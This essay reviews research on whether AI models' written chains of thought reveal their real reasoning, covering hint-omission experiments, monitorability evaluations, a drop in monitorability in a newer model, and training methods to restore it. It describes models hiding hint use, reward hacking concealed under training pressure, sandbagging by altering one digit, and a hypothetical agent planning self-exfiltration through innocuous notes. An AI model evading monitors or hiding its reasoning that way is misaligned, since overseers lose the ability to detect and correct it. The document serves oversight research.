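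R1 mostly worked out its answers to the hard questions as it wrote, whereas GPT-OSS had partly worked out its answers before its text reached them, even on these questions. Which questions are hard depends on the model. On the recall questions, smaller models trained on R1's output were less far ahead of their text than R1 was during the first half of their reasoning.

Stopping R1 as soon as the probe was 95% confident saved 68% of the tokens on the recall questions and kept 97% of R1's accuracy, so R1 had not needed most of the text it wrote. But some of its reasoning on these questions was genuine. When asked what a line of code prints in Python 3, R1 first favoured the answer that would be right in Python 2. It then wrote about the difference between the versions, and the probe's prediction changed at about the same time. Reconsiderations and sudden realizations were also about twice as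 frequent in answers where the probe was not always confident.

Models may settle on actions early too. In *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026), a probe could predict whether a model would use a software tool, sometimes before the model had written any reasoning. Pushing the model's activations towards the opposite decision changed what it did in 7–79% of cases, depending on the model and the test. The model then often wrote a justification for the new choice.

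*Why2Speak* (2026) reports a contrary case in a model that can act or abstain. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, probes scored only 0.64–0.68 through the first three-quarters of the reasoning, about the same as a prediction from the text alone. They scored 0.976 at the end, but a probe there may only pick up what the model has just written, so that score can't show that the model had the stated reason from the beginning.

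### Hints that models don't mention

Another test plants a reason for an answer and checks whether the model reports it. Turpin and colleagues (2023) compared similar questions that differed in one biasing feature. According to *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, the feature affected the models' answers, but the models did not mention it in their chains-of-thought.

In April 2025, Anthropic tested whether two reasoning models mention hints that influence their answers, such as "a Stanford Professor indicates the answer is [A]". When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. For a group of more worrying hints, including one that told the model it had gained unauthorized access to the answer, Claude's rate was 41% and R1's was 19%. The chains-of-thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those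 that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

Reinforcement learning on difficult mathematics and programming at first made Claude mention hints more often, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. Anthropic also rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to choose these answers more than 99% of the time, but in most settings they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. They often made up an argument for the wrong answer.

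Some failures to mention a hint may have innocent explanations. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) attributes part of the apparent unfaithfulness in such tests to incomplete text. A model may also reach the hinted answer without the hint. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the same multiple-choice questions twice with no hints. The model answered 52 questions wrongly the first time and got 16 of those right the second time. Anthropic corrected for random guessing, but this may not be enough, because a model that has ruled out two of the four options chooses only between the other two.

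Anthropic found that models mentioned hints less often on harder questions. This need not contradict the finding that R1 reasons more genuinely on harder questions, because a hard question does not make the hint any harder to use. A model that can't solve a chemistry problem has more reason to follow the professor's answer, and it can still do so without writing out any reasoning.

### Clues that take some working out

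A commenter on *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, an online post about Anthropic's experiment, objected that the hidden reasoning was brief enough to fit easily into one forward pass. The commenter hoped monitoring would work for reasoning too long for that, such as planning how to avoid being caught. Anthropic acknowledged that its tasks did not require a chain-of-thought.

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) describes an experiment with harder clues. Three models received mathematics problems that they had failed in all ten attempts, together with a clue to the answer. The answers were whole numbers, which made guessing impractical. Some of the 131 clues stated the number outright, while others required work, such as counting the characters in a Latin phrase and adding 4,002. METR also asked each model to solve the clues without written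 reasoning, to find out which ones it could solve only by writing.

METR checked whether the model mentioned the clue or wrote out the main steps of solving it. For example, given the clue "7 + 8 * 2", a model might write that it saw 8 times 2 in a dream, then add 7 to get 23. That explanation of where the numbers came from is false, but a reader can follow the calculation. In 21,272 runs with clues that needed written reasoning, METR found only three in which a model plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor wrote out the main steps. The models did not reliably meet the stricter standard of mentioning the clue, even when the clues were complex. They needed to write out the calculation but could do so without giving their reason for it.

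METR then had OpenAI's o3 judge from the text whether a model had used a clue, without showing o3 the clue. o3 correctly identified 99.3% of the runs with a clue and 96.2% of those without. It still identified about 99% of the runs with a clue when the model hadn't needed to write anything to understand it, so text can reveal that a model used a clue even when the model doesn't need the text.

These rates would produce many false alarms if misconduct were rare. If 100 of 100,000 runs involved misconduct, such a monitor would catch about 99 of them and wrongly flag about 3,800 others, so only one alarm in 39 would be real.

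The test also made detection easier than it might be in practice. Without special prompting, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mostly ignored the clues, so METR forcefully told the models to use them, which may have led them to mention the clues more. The runs with and without clues also used different problems and prompts. Expert prompt writers spent 119 hours trying to make models hide their use of clues. Even then, o3 detected it, but partly because the resulting text was so strange, as when one prompt had the model write like a caveman who reads numbers from the stars.

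### Three ways for text to fail

Liu and colleagues distinguish three failures that would undermine monitoring. In post-hoc reasoning, the model settles on an answer early and then writes a justification for it. In encoded reasoning, the text contains the steps in a form a monitor can't read. In internalized reasoning, the model computes the answer in its activations while writing something irrelevant, much as it can while writing filler tokens.

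To tell these failures apart, they measure how likely the model is to give the same answer after three changes. They remove the text (which tests necessity), reword it (paraphrasability) or swap it for equally long reasoning about another problem (substantivity). If p is the probability of the answer with the original text and q the probability after removing or swapping it, then

score = (log p − log q) / −(log p + log q)

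For rewording, p and q are swapped in the numerator, so a loss gives a negative score. A score near zero means the change made little difference.

| Kind of reasoning | Text removed | Text reworded | Text swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | Positive | Near zero | Positive |
| Encoded | Positive | Negative | Positive |
| Internalized | Positive | Near zero | Near zero |
| Post-hoc | Near zero | Not predictable | Not predictable |

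A score is hard to interpret on its own. It is 0.91 if removing the text lowers the probability of the answer from 90% to 10%, but still 0.83 if the probability falls only from 99% to 90%, even though the model hardly needed the text in that case. So it is important that Liu and colleagues compared each model's scores with its scores from before it was trained to fail.

Researchers trained copies of a 7-billion-parameter model to show three ways that written reasoning can fail to reflect a model's actual reasoning, on tasks such as finding the largest island in a grid. One copy learned to write its reasoning in a code, and another to write about a different task before giving the right answer. A third received the answer in the prompt and learned to write reasoning for it anyway. Each failure showed up in the expected test score, though the sign of encoded reasoning tended to fade with further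 training. Failures that arise without deliberate training may be less clear-cut. A model could also pass all three tests and still leave out a fact that an overseer needs.

### OpenAI's tests of monitorability

Overseers care most about whether a monitor can tell what a model is doing, and OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced 13 evaluations, in 24 environments, that measure this directly. They are of three types:

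- Intervention tests change something in the task, for example by adding a hint, and check whether the monitor can tell why the model's behaviour changed.
- Process tests use problems with few possible solutions, such as a proof that needs one of certain theorems, and check whether the monitor can tell which steps the model took.
- Outcome-property tests check whether the monitor can predict something measurable about the result, such as whether the model cheated on a programming task.

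The score is the true-positive rate (the share of real cases the monitor catches) times the true-negative rate (the share of innocent cases it clears). A monitor that catches 80% of cheating and clears 90% of honest work scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that flags everything catches all the cheating but scores 0 because it clears no honest work, and one that flips a coin scores 0.25.

OpenAI found most frontier reasoning models fairly easy to monitor. In almost every setting, a monitor did much better with the chain of thought than with only the model's actions and outputs. One exception was a test of whether models reveal that they are trying to please the user, where scores were very low. This fits METR's expectation that such simple influences may leave no trace in the text.

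In OpenAI's experiments, models were usually easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer. In Anthropic's experiment, chains-of-thought that didn't mention a hint were longer than those that did. The two results are compatible because OpenAI varied how much models reasoned across many tasks, while Anthropic compared texts that did or didn't report one simple influence. More reasoning gives a monitor more evidence on average, but a model can write a long justification of a hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

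OpenAI also trained a series of models with increasing amounts of computation. At the same level of ability, a smaller model that reasoned for longer tended to be easier to monitor than a larger one that reasoned briefly. OpenAI had expected larger models to be harder to monitor because they can do more in each forward pass. Choosing the smaller model means using more computation or giving up a little ability, a tradeoff OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". OpenAI trained each model only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

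In two large reinforcement learning runs, monitorability rose early on and then changed little. One test, covering cases where models deliberately did badly, seemed to show a late fall, but Guan and colleagues traced this to noise. They had sampled each problem 30 times with the intervention and 30 times without. When an intervention has no real effect, chance will make it look effective about half the time, and the monitor then loses points for missing an influence that didn't exist. They now use some of the samples to choose the problems and the rest to compute the score. With this split, the late stage of training had too few valid problems to compute a score. The pattern across the two runs did not hold for the models OpenAI released the following year.

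### Text that is necessary but incomplete

Emmons and colleagues (2025) argued that earlier failures of monitoring came from tasks that models could do without a chain-of-thought. In their own experiments, which used tasks that required one, monitoring worked almost perfectly. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) looked for exceptions to this pattern in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*.

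In one study, researchers gave Qwen3-8B the records of patients with thyroid conditions, each with 22 attributes, and had it choose among ten diagnoses. They counted the written reasoning as necessary if the model had less than a 1% chance of reaching the right diagnosis without it. Then they removed one attribute at a time and sampled at least a thousand new chains of thought to see how the answers changed.

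Suppose the model gives the right diagnosis 50% of the time when it is given the patient's sex and 40% when it isn't. Then at least 10 of every 50 right answers, or 20%, depend on the patient's sex. If the model gives sex as a reason in fewer than 20% of those answers, its text leaves out some of that influence.

By this measure, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers that required the text, and a field about the hormone thyroxine influenced at least 24%. The model almost never gave either as a reason. It often copied out the whole record first, but mentioning a field did not count as giving it as a reason.

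The model might have needed the text only for other parts of the diagnosis and added the effect of sex at the end, in a single pass. To test this, Bürger and colleagues took reasoning the model had written without the attribute in the prompt and cut it off where the answer had settled. They then added the attribute to the prompt, left the reasoning unchanged and had the model answer. This produced only about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine field. Most of the influence must therefore have worked through the written reasoning, which the attribute changed without being named there.

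These results refute the claim that necessary text reveals everything important behind an answer. They are weaker evidence about planned misconduct, because a slight bias spread over hundreds of tokens is not a plan. The models had at most 31 billion parameters and the tasks were harmless. The threshold above which a model should mention an influence is also debatable; Bürger and colleagues set it at 8 percentage points. They still expect text to become monitorable when a model has to devote many consecutive passes to what the monitor is looking for, which they think was probably the case in Emmons and colleagues' experiments.

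### A harmful plan in harmless sentences

Korbak and colleagues argue that a model would have to write out long plans, but the notes it needs to make them may look harmless.

An agent that maintains a company's servers might intend to copy itself to an outside computer. It might write that the backup runs at two in the morning, that the backup account can read every folder and that network traffic is heavy until three. Each note is true, and the agent may need it to continue. The agent's purpose would alarm a reader, but it doesn't have to appear in the text. The purpose doesn't change between steps, so the network could derive it again from the prompt in every pass or look it up in the activations stored at earlier positions.

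An overseer might still ask what the notes are for. METR's models could be caught because they did calculations unrelated to the problem they were given, even when they gave a false reason for doing them. Notes about backups would look just as odd from an agent correcting a spelling mistake on a web page. But if the agent's job is to run the backups, those notes are part of the work, and a reader would learn nothing from them.

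An agent that has to plan at length would find it harder to leave its purpose out of the written text. If it compares several routes by how likely each is to attract attention, the results of one comparison feed into the next. Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to work in cases like this. But an agent that needs to make only one improper choice at the end of a long, honest analysis can keep that choice in its activations. To do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, for example, it could solve a problem correctly in writing and then change one digit, which would look like an ordinary mistake.

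An overseer can therefore rely on the argument from necessity only for harms that require extended reasoning about the harmful part itself. Korbak and colleagues say it is an open question whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning, and they expect fewer dangerous tasks to need written reasoning as models do more of their reasoning in their activations.

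## Why newer models need to write less

Training can teach a model to do internally the reasoning it used to write out. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024), Deng, Choi and Shieber trained a model to write its steps before the answer. They then continued training while deleting the steps from the training examples, a few tokens at a time from the start, until only the questions and answers remained.

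For 62 × 79, the full version might contain 558, then 4340, then 4898. Once 558 is removed, the model still has to write 4340 and the correct total, so the only new thing it must learn at this stage is to compute 558 in its activations. When 4340 is removed too, the model can already compute 558 internally.

With this method, GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model from 2019, learned to multiply two nine-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy and no written steps. With ordinary training on questions and answers, it did not get beyond four digits. Mistral 7B, a larger model, learned to solve more than half of the GSM8K school math problems without written steps. The network in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, which stored products of pairs of digits and looked them up later, was trained the same way.

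Writing out a nine-digit multiplication takes far more than twelve sequential steps, so GPT-2 Small, which has twelve layers, cannot have done the same steps one per layer. It must have learned to do many of them at once, which multiplication allows. This training would presumably not work for problems whose steps must be done in order.

People also stop writing down steps they have practised. A child who has done enough column addition no longer notes the carried 1. The child drops the note because it has become a nuisance, whereas Deng and colleagues removed the steps from the network's training. The child can also write the 1 again if a teacher asks, but a network trained only on bare answers at the end may not be able to write out its steps, because nothing at that stage kept the skill in use.

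### Four influences on two measures

Deng and colleagues set out to remove the written steps. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) looks for causes in the ordinary stages of building a model and relates four of them to no-CoT ability and CoT controllability.

| Influence | Effect |
|---|---|
| Pretraining that lowers perplexity | Raises no-CoT ability |
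| Some changes of architecture | Raise no-CoT ability |
| Reinforcement learning | Can raise CoT controllability |
| Training on text generated by models | Can raise CoT controllability |

A model that is better at solving problems without a chain of thought can leave more of its reasoning unwritten, and better control over its chain of thought lets it shape whatever it does write. OpenAI concludes that the results together indicate that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

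### What perplexity has to do with reasoning

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token. Perplexity measures how well it does so on text it has not seen. If the model gives the n tokens that actually come next the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, then

perplexity = (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n)

If a model assigns three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

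Learning to predict text can train a model to reason internally, because people often leave out their working when they write. A travel diary might say that three tickets at 17 dollars and one at 24 came to 75 dollars in all. The writer did the sum without showing it, so a model learning to predict the 75 has to do it in a single pass. A model learns to write out steps from textbooks that show their working, and learns to do without them from text like the diary.

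Such tokens are rare, so even a large improvement on them barely changes the average. If a model's probability for the 75 rises from 1% to 50% and nothing else changes in a text of 1,000 tokens, its perplexity falls by only 0.4%. A small fall in perplexity can therefore come from a large gain in internal calculation or from better guesses about spelling or style.

*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, December 2026) presents evidence that models with lower perplexity at the end of pretraining reliably did more without written reasoning after the rest of their training. Since lowering perplexity is the aim of pretraining, a developer who wanted to avoid this effect would have to accept a worse model.

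Larger networks trained on more text tend to have both lower perplexity and more room for internal computation, so a correlation between models doesn't show that perplexity itself matters. Comparing networks with the same perplexity but different numbers of layers could separate the two. OpenAI found that some architectural changes also improve no-CoT ability, and draganover treats architecture as a further influence, so perplexity cannot be the whole explanation.

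Comparing perplexity between different companies' models takes extra care because perplexity depends on how each model splits text into tokens. For example, two models might predict a word equally well, each giving it a total probability of 1/16. A model that treats the word as one token would have a perplexity of 16 on it, while a model that splits it into two tokens, each with a probability of 1/4, would have a perplexity of 4.

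### Two findings about reinforcement learning

In March 2026, OpenAI reported that more training after pretraining quickly reduces control, as it did when OLMo-3 trained on mathematics. Eight months later, in an apparent reversal, the company found that reinforcement learning can increase control.

Both can be true if the effect depends on what the training rewards. When training rewards only the answer to a mathematics problem, a model gains nothing by obeying an instruction about the style of its reasoning, and it may lose whatever control it had over that style. Frontier models now also train on long tasks in which they have to follow many instructions at once and communicate with people and other models, and this skill may carry over into their reasoning. Training on text generated by other models might have a similar effect if the text contains many examples of instructions followed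 exactly. These explanations are guesses, but developers could test them by varying the tasks while keeping the amount of training the same.

### Why the measures are imperfect

OpenAI calls both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, and each can overstate or understate it. No-CoT ability shows what reasoning a model could leave unwritten, but the text may still reveal that reasoning, as it did in METR's experiment with clues.

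A model that can control its reasoning when asked might never disguise it unprompted. The average score also combines adding and restyling text with leaving text out, which Van Deventer and colleagues found to be separate abilities.

Monitorability can also fall while both measures stay the same. Training that discourages a model from mentioning a particular thing may stop the model from mentioning it without making the model any better at mental arithmetic or at following instructions about its text.

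### What changed with GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, better at controlling its chain-of-thought, and less likely to include incriminating information there. When instructed to evade monitoring in tests, Astra sometimes evaded monitors that were given only its reasoning. The monitors OpenAI uses in practice also receive the model's actions. According to OpenAI's system card, monitors given only the actions work better on Astra than on Sol.

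Monitorability fell unevenly. On some of OpenAI's standard tests, Astra was almost perfectly monitorable or about as monitorable as Sol. On the others, part of the difference arises because Astra writes less, which gives a monitor less text to examine.

The increase in control looks dramatic, but a chain-of-thought counts as a failure after a single slip, so steady improvement can look like a jump. Suppose a chain-of-thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens has about 50 sentences and the model is equally likely to slip in each. The scores for texts of that length then imply these rates:

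| Model | Chains-of-thought that complied | Implied slips per 100 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.7% | 7.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% | 3.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% | 1.0 |

On these assumptions, Sol slips a little less than half as often as GPT-5.5, and Astra a little more than a quarter as often as Sol. The improvement did speed up, but much less abruptly than the middle column suggests. (Real slips are not this regular. A model that always opens with "Okay" may fail in its first word.)

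In another respect, the comparison understates the change, because it matches chains-of-thought by length. Astra usually writes less than Sol on the same problem, and models have more control over shorter texts, so the gap in control between the two is probably wider when they work on the same task.

Lower monitorability also makes other evidence about Astra harder to interpret. OpenAI ran Astra on more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks and found about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as with Sol. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Sol misbehaved 100 times and a monitor caught 90 cases. If the monitor flagged Astra 45 times, Astra may have misbehaved 50 times if the monitor still caught 90% of cases, or 75 times if it caught only 60%. Misbehaviour would then have fallen by either a half or a quarter. This problem is smaller if the monitor relied more on actions, which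 are hard to conceal in a coding task, than on reasoning.

### Capability, loops or pressure

In late 2025, while working at OpenAI, Korbak gave a talk called *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, which listed four things that could stop monitoring from being useful: drift away from readable English, direct training pressure on the text, indirect effects of training, and a move to designs that reason without text. When Astra came out, Korbak attributed its lower monitorability to a jump in intelligence rather than to any of these four, and specifically ruled out direct pressure on the chain-of-thought and changes of architecture.

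In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist gives three reasons why the company's ability to rely on monitoring is "progressively diminishing" (Pachocki, 2026). Better pretraining has made models much smarter even without written reasoning. Models have also become better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. Finally, their reasoning increasingly blends with tool use and with messages to people and other AIs, much of which OpenAI has to supervise.

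The blending matters because OpenAI's case for monitoring depends on a rule against judging the chain-of-thought during training. If a model learns to keep certain statements out of its messages, and its messages and reasoning come to resemble each other, it may keep those statements out of its reasoning too. Training would then put pressure on the reasoning without anyone breaking the rule. Pachocki's account therefore allows for indirect effects of training, as well as greater ability, as possible reasons that newer models write less.

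Critics doubt that ability explains the whole drop. Astra's no-CoT time horizon, probably 15 to 40 minutes, is well above what they would have expected from its general ability and the trend in earlier models. As far as they know, nobody predicted so large a fall in monitorability. They also point out that Astra has more control after more reinforcement learning, whereas the March finding was that such training reduced control. They also suspect the training data plays a part, since it may now contain many descriptions of AI companies reading their models' reasoning.

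Much of the public argument has been about recurrent depth, which means running a model's layers in a loop. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report by The Information that Astra uses it. OpenAI staff reply that the effect on monitorability is small and that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

That reply rules out anything like the thousandfold increase in depth that a long series of latent steps would bring. It is weaker evidence about the difference between Astra and Sol, because GPT-4 dates from 2023 and later models may have been shallower. For example, if the depths were 100 for GPT-4, 60 for Sol and 180 for Astra (invented figures), Astra would be within a factor of two of GPT-4 but three times as deep as Sol.

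Even a modest increase in depth might matter. Biran and colleagues corrected many wrong answers to two-step questions by copying later activations back to an earlier layer, and a loop does something similar every time it runs. But doubling the depth can at most double the number of steps in a calculation that has to go one step at a time. Nobody has shown how either effect translates into minutes of human work, so we cannot tell from the size of the rise in Astra's horizon whether loops contributed to it.

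### An experiment with training pressure

Google measured the effect of direct pressure in a small training run, separate from any production model, in which the training process could see the model's thoughts. The safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes the run. Google looked at reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the scoring to earn reward without doing the task as intended.

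Over the run, features of the solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, while words associated with hacking became 61% less common in the reasoning. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about equally often throughout.

If the number of hacks grew as much as the associated features did, every 100 hacks at the start would have become 126 by the end, and the unmentioned ones would have risen from 11 to 46. The model would still have mentioned 80 hacks, down from 89. Its use of words associated with hacking fell much further than that, so it presumably also used briefer or milder descriptions for many of the hacks it did mention.

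The comparison run makes this good evidence that pressure on the text can hide misconduct without making it rarer. It doesn't show that this happened to Astra. OpenAI denies putting direct pressure on Astra's reasoning, and an indirect effect through its messages might be much weaker.

### What would tell the explanations apart

The explanations predict different results, some of which OpenAI could check with models it already has.

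| Suspected cause | What to expect if it matters |
|---|---|
| Better pretraining | Astra's no-CoT ability is about what its perplexity would predict from earlier models |
| Recurrent depth | Its no-CoT ability is higher than that, and an otherwise identical model without loops does worse |
| Training pressure | Monitorability falls during reinforcement learning, mostly for behaviour that training penalizes |

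To compare Astra with earlier models, researchers would have to fit the trend without Astra, because an outlier would pull the trend line towards itself. Even a clear gap would not prove that loops caused it, since other changes in design or data could have the same effect. Training two models that differ only in their loops would be more convincing, and smaller models might be enough for a first test.

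OpenAI could look for training pressure by running the same tests on copies of the model saved at different points in training. If the model can already solve problems without a chain of thought when pretraining ends, that ability can't have come from reinforcement learning. Control of the reasoning that appears later probably does come from reinforcement learning, and Astra's control increased during training. This increase fits OpenAI's general finding about reinforcement learning, but it doesn't show whether the training rewarded control of the reasoning or made the model better at following instructions in general.

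Critics also argue that the decline in Astra's monitorability is concentrated in tests of destructive actions, sabotage and health questions, where a model might have reason to keep its thoughts out of the text. This pattern would be hard to explain by ability alone if all the tests needed the same amount of written reasoning, but these may need less. A model can delete a file or slant its medical advice without much calculation, so Astra may no longer need to write out its reasoning on these tasks. Measuring how well Astra does on each test without a chain-of-thought would show which explanation is right.

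Outsiders cannot do most of this, because OpenAI doesn't let users turn off Astra's reasoning and doesn't publish its intermediate models. In *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, Constantin (2026) points out that Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 position paper that asked developers to evaluate and report monitorability, and that under the European Union's code of practice, developers file such a report with the EU's AI Office.

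### Trends at other developers

The UK's AI Security Institute had predicted a decline before Astra was public. In *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026), Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 interviews with experts from AI companies, government, universities and non-profits. They considered several sources of information about a model, including its chain-of-thought, behaviour, activations and memory, and concluded that the foundations of oversight are likely to erode unless someone intervenes.

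The institute then tracked these foundations while testing frontier models before release. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. This is stronger evidence than another analysis of Astra would be, because the institute doesn't sell models and had written down its expectation beforehand.

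The finding also covers more than written reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes monitors that typically review both a model's actions and its reasoning text. A model that writes less is harder to catch from its reasoning text, but its actions may still make it easy to catch.

Some older models have more control over their chain-of-thought than newer ones. In OpenAI's March tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored higher than any of the newer frontier models. Claude Mythos Preview had more control with the default prompt than its successor, Mythos 5.1. In October, Cheng reported that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro still had more control than any current model, and that even weaker Gemini models tended to have more than OpenAI's models.

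OpenAI's models before Astra had unusually little control over their reasoning, and Astra has largely caught up with models that other companies had already released. One suggested reason for the earlier gap is that Anthropic accidentally graded some of its models' reasoning during training, which OpenAI tried to avoid. If so, Astra may have gained similar control in another way. Some of the decline in monitorability may also have happened before there was evidence of it. Gemini 3.1 Pro came out before the CoT-Control test existed, so nobody measured its control at the time.

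## How scratchpads can be made to carry the reasoning

A model may write out its reasoning because it needs the text, because training has made the benefits of writing outweigh its drawbacks, or out of habit. Developers can try to change any of these. Making the text necessary would be the most reliable approach, since a model that can't finish a task without writing has to write something, but better pretraining keeps reducing the need. Most methods researchers have tested try to change the habit.

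### Rewarding text that predicts the output

An obvious way to make the text more informative is to reward a model when a monitor that reads its reasoning judges its behaviour correctly. MacDermott and colleagues (2025) tried this and got small, inconsistent gains. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, suggest that a verdict of right or wrong provides too little information for training. The method also requires developers to know in advance which behaviour to look for. Anwar and colleagues instead reward reasoning that makes the model's output easier to predict, whatever the output is.

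They measure this with mutual information, which is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

mutual information = uncertainty before reading the text − uncertainty after reading it

If an output can take two forms, with probabilities p and 1 − p, its uncertainty in bits is −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂ (1 − p). This is 1 bit for a coin toss and 0 when the outcome is certain. Suppose a coding agent cheats on a test in half of its runs, and its reasoning mentions cheating in half of them. The table shows four invented sets of 100 runs.

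| How text and action are related | Mentions cheating, cheats | Mentions cheating, works honestly | No mention, cheats | No mention, works honestly | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 bits |
| Loosely | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 0.28 bits |
| Perfectly | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 1 bit |
| Perfectly, but reversed | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 1 bit |

In the second row, a reader of the text can guess the action correctly 80% of the time. That leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty, so the text supplies 0.28 bits.

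During training, the model attempts each prompt several times. Anwar and colleagues compute how probable an output is after its own reasoning, and compare this with its average probability after the reasoning from every attempt in the group:

reward = log(probability after its own reasoning / average probability) / number of tokens in the output

Suppose the model makes four attempts and the output is a single token. If the output has a probability of 80% after its own reasoning and 10%, 6% and 4% after the reasoning from the other three attempts, the average is 25% and the reward is log(0.80 / 0.25), or about 1.16. If the probability were 80% after all four texts, the reward would be zero, because it would make no difference which one the model had written.

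The method also gives the same reward to all of the most informative quarter of attempts at each prompt, so training concentrates on the least informative texts. It penalises the model if it starts to produce different outputs after the same text, because otherwise the model could raise its score by giving words a private meaning. Training uses no examples of misbehaviour and no verdicts from a monitor, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to evade. The main drawback is the computation needed to score every output against every text in its group.

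### Results on damaged and undamaged models

Anwar and colleagues first tested the method on three models whose reasoning text had become less useful to a monitor, each for a different reason.

Training GPT-OSS-120B to reason briefly cut its median reasoning on graduate-level science questions from 881 tokens to 261. It also lowered a judge model's score for how complete and readable the text was from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. Mutual-information training raised the score to 3.66 and added 123 tokens, recovering 56% of the lost score while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24% of the lost score, and simply rewarding the model for writing more worked at least as well, though it produced longer text.

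The second was a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned to pass the visible tests of short programming tasks by cheating, and to hide this from a monitor. The third was a customer-support model that Anwar and colleagues had trained on invented documents, following a recipe by Haskins and colleagues (2026). The documents first taught the model to conceal product defects, then described a monitor that would have it shut down if its reasoning revealed the concealment. The last row of the table is the rate of misbehaviour multiplied by the share that the monitor missed.

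| | Coding model, before | Coding model, after | Support model, before | Support model, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheats, or denies a defect | 86% | 27% | 56% | 25% |
| Share of this that the monitor catches | 1% | 37% | 40% | 93% |
| Misbehaves and escapes the monitor | 85% | 17% | 34% | 2% |

False alarms on the coding model rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Length doesn't explain the result, because a coding model rewarded only for length wrote equally long text and had only 3.9% of its cheating caught. The recovery was incomplete, since the support model had denied defects less than 1% of the time before the documents taught it to. After training, the coding model wrote correct programs 49% of the time, up from 11%, but about a quarter of its programs now neither worked nor cheated successfully.

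Most of the coding model's improvement came from cheating less, rather than admitting it more. When Anwar and colleagues gave the original model the retrained model's reasoning, it wrote correct programs 48% of the time, compared with 12% when it used its own. The original model could already write code without cheating when given honest reasoning, and the training mainly got it to write such reasoning.

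The method also helped undamaged models. Anwar and colleagues trained a small reasoning model separately on three sets of harmful requests and had a monitor predict, from part of the reasoning, whether the response would be unsafe. The monitor's accuracy, averaged over safe and unsafe responses, rose from 64% to 75% on one set and by about 5 points on each of the others, although the model's reasoning got slightly shorter. Before training, the model often wrote a plan to comply and then gave a safe answer. On the set with the largest accuracy gain, the share of partial texts leading to safe answers that contained such a plan fell from 69% to 24% after training.

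The gain was much smaller for the undamaged GPT-OSS-120B on science questions. Its score rose from 3.79 to 3.84 while the median length of its reasoning grew by 44%, though the score was already close to the maximum and had little room to rise.

### Predicting an output without explaining it

The last row of the table about cheating shows that text can predict the output perfectly while appearing to mean the opposite. The penalty for changing what follows a given text discourages a model from adopting such a reversed code, but it doesn't correct one the model already has.

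A model could also copy its answer into its reasoning. In a test on 50 science questions, the model's actual reasoning scored 97% as high as a bare copy of the answer, so the reward alone gives a model almost no incentive to explain anything. The models kept reasoning anyway, and Anwar and colleagues attribute this to the models' earlier training, perhaps with help from the penalty. Copying also contributed little to the results. About a third of the coding model's texts contained copied code, but deleting it only lowered the share of cheating the monitor caught from 37% to 36%.

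A harder problem is that the reward counts only what the text adds to the prompt. Suppose a prompt says that a professor favours option A, and the model then answers A every time. The prompt alone is enough to predict the answer, so mentioning the professor adds nothing to the reward. The more consistently something in the prompt influences the answer, the less this training rewards the model for reporting it. With longer outputs, the text can still get some reward because the wording varies even when the decision doesn't. A text that clearly leads to one diagnosis can also get a high reward even if it omits that the patient's sex influenced the diagnosis.

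In one more encouraging comparison, the share of cases where the coding model's written reasoning matched what its program did rose from 7% to 79%. Cutting the reasoning short also changed the outcome about six times as much as before, so the programs depended more on it. Among the programs that still cheated, the monitor caught 65 of the 88 whose reasoning matched the program, but only 6 of the other 56. On the harmful requests, the answers did not become more dependent on the reasoning.

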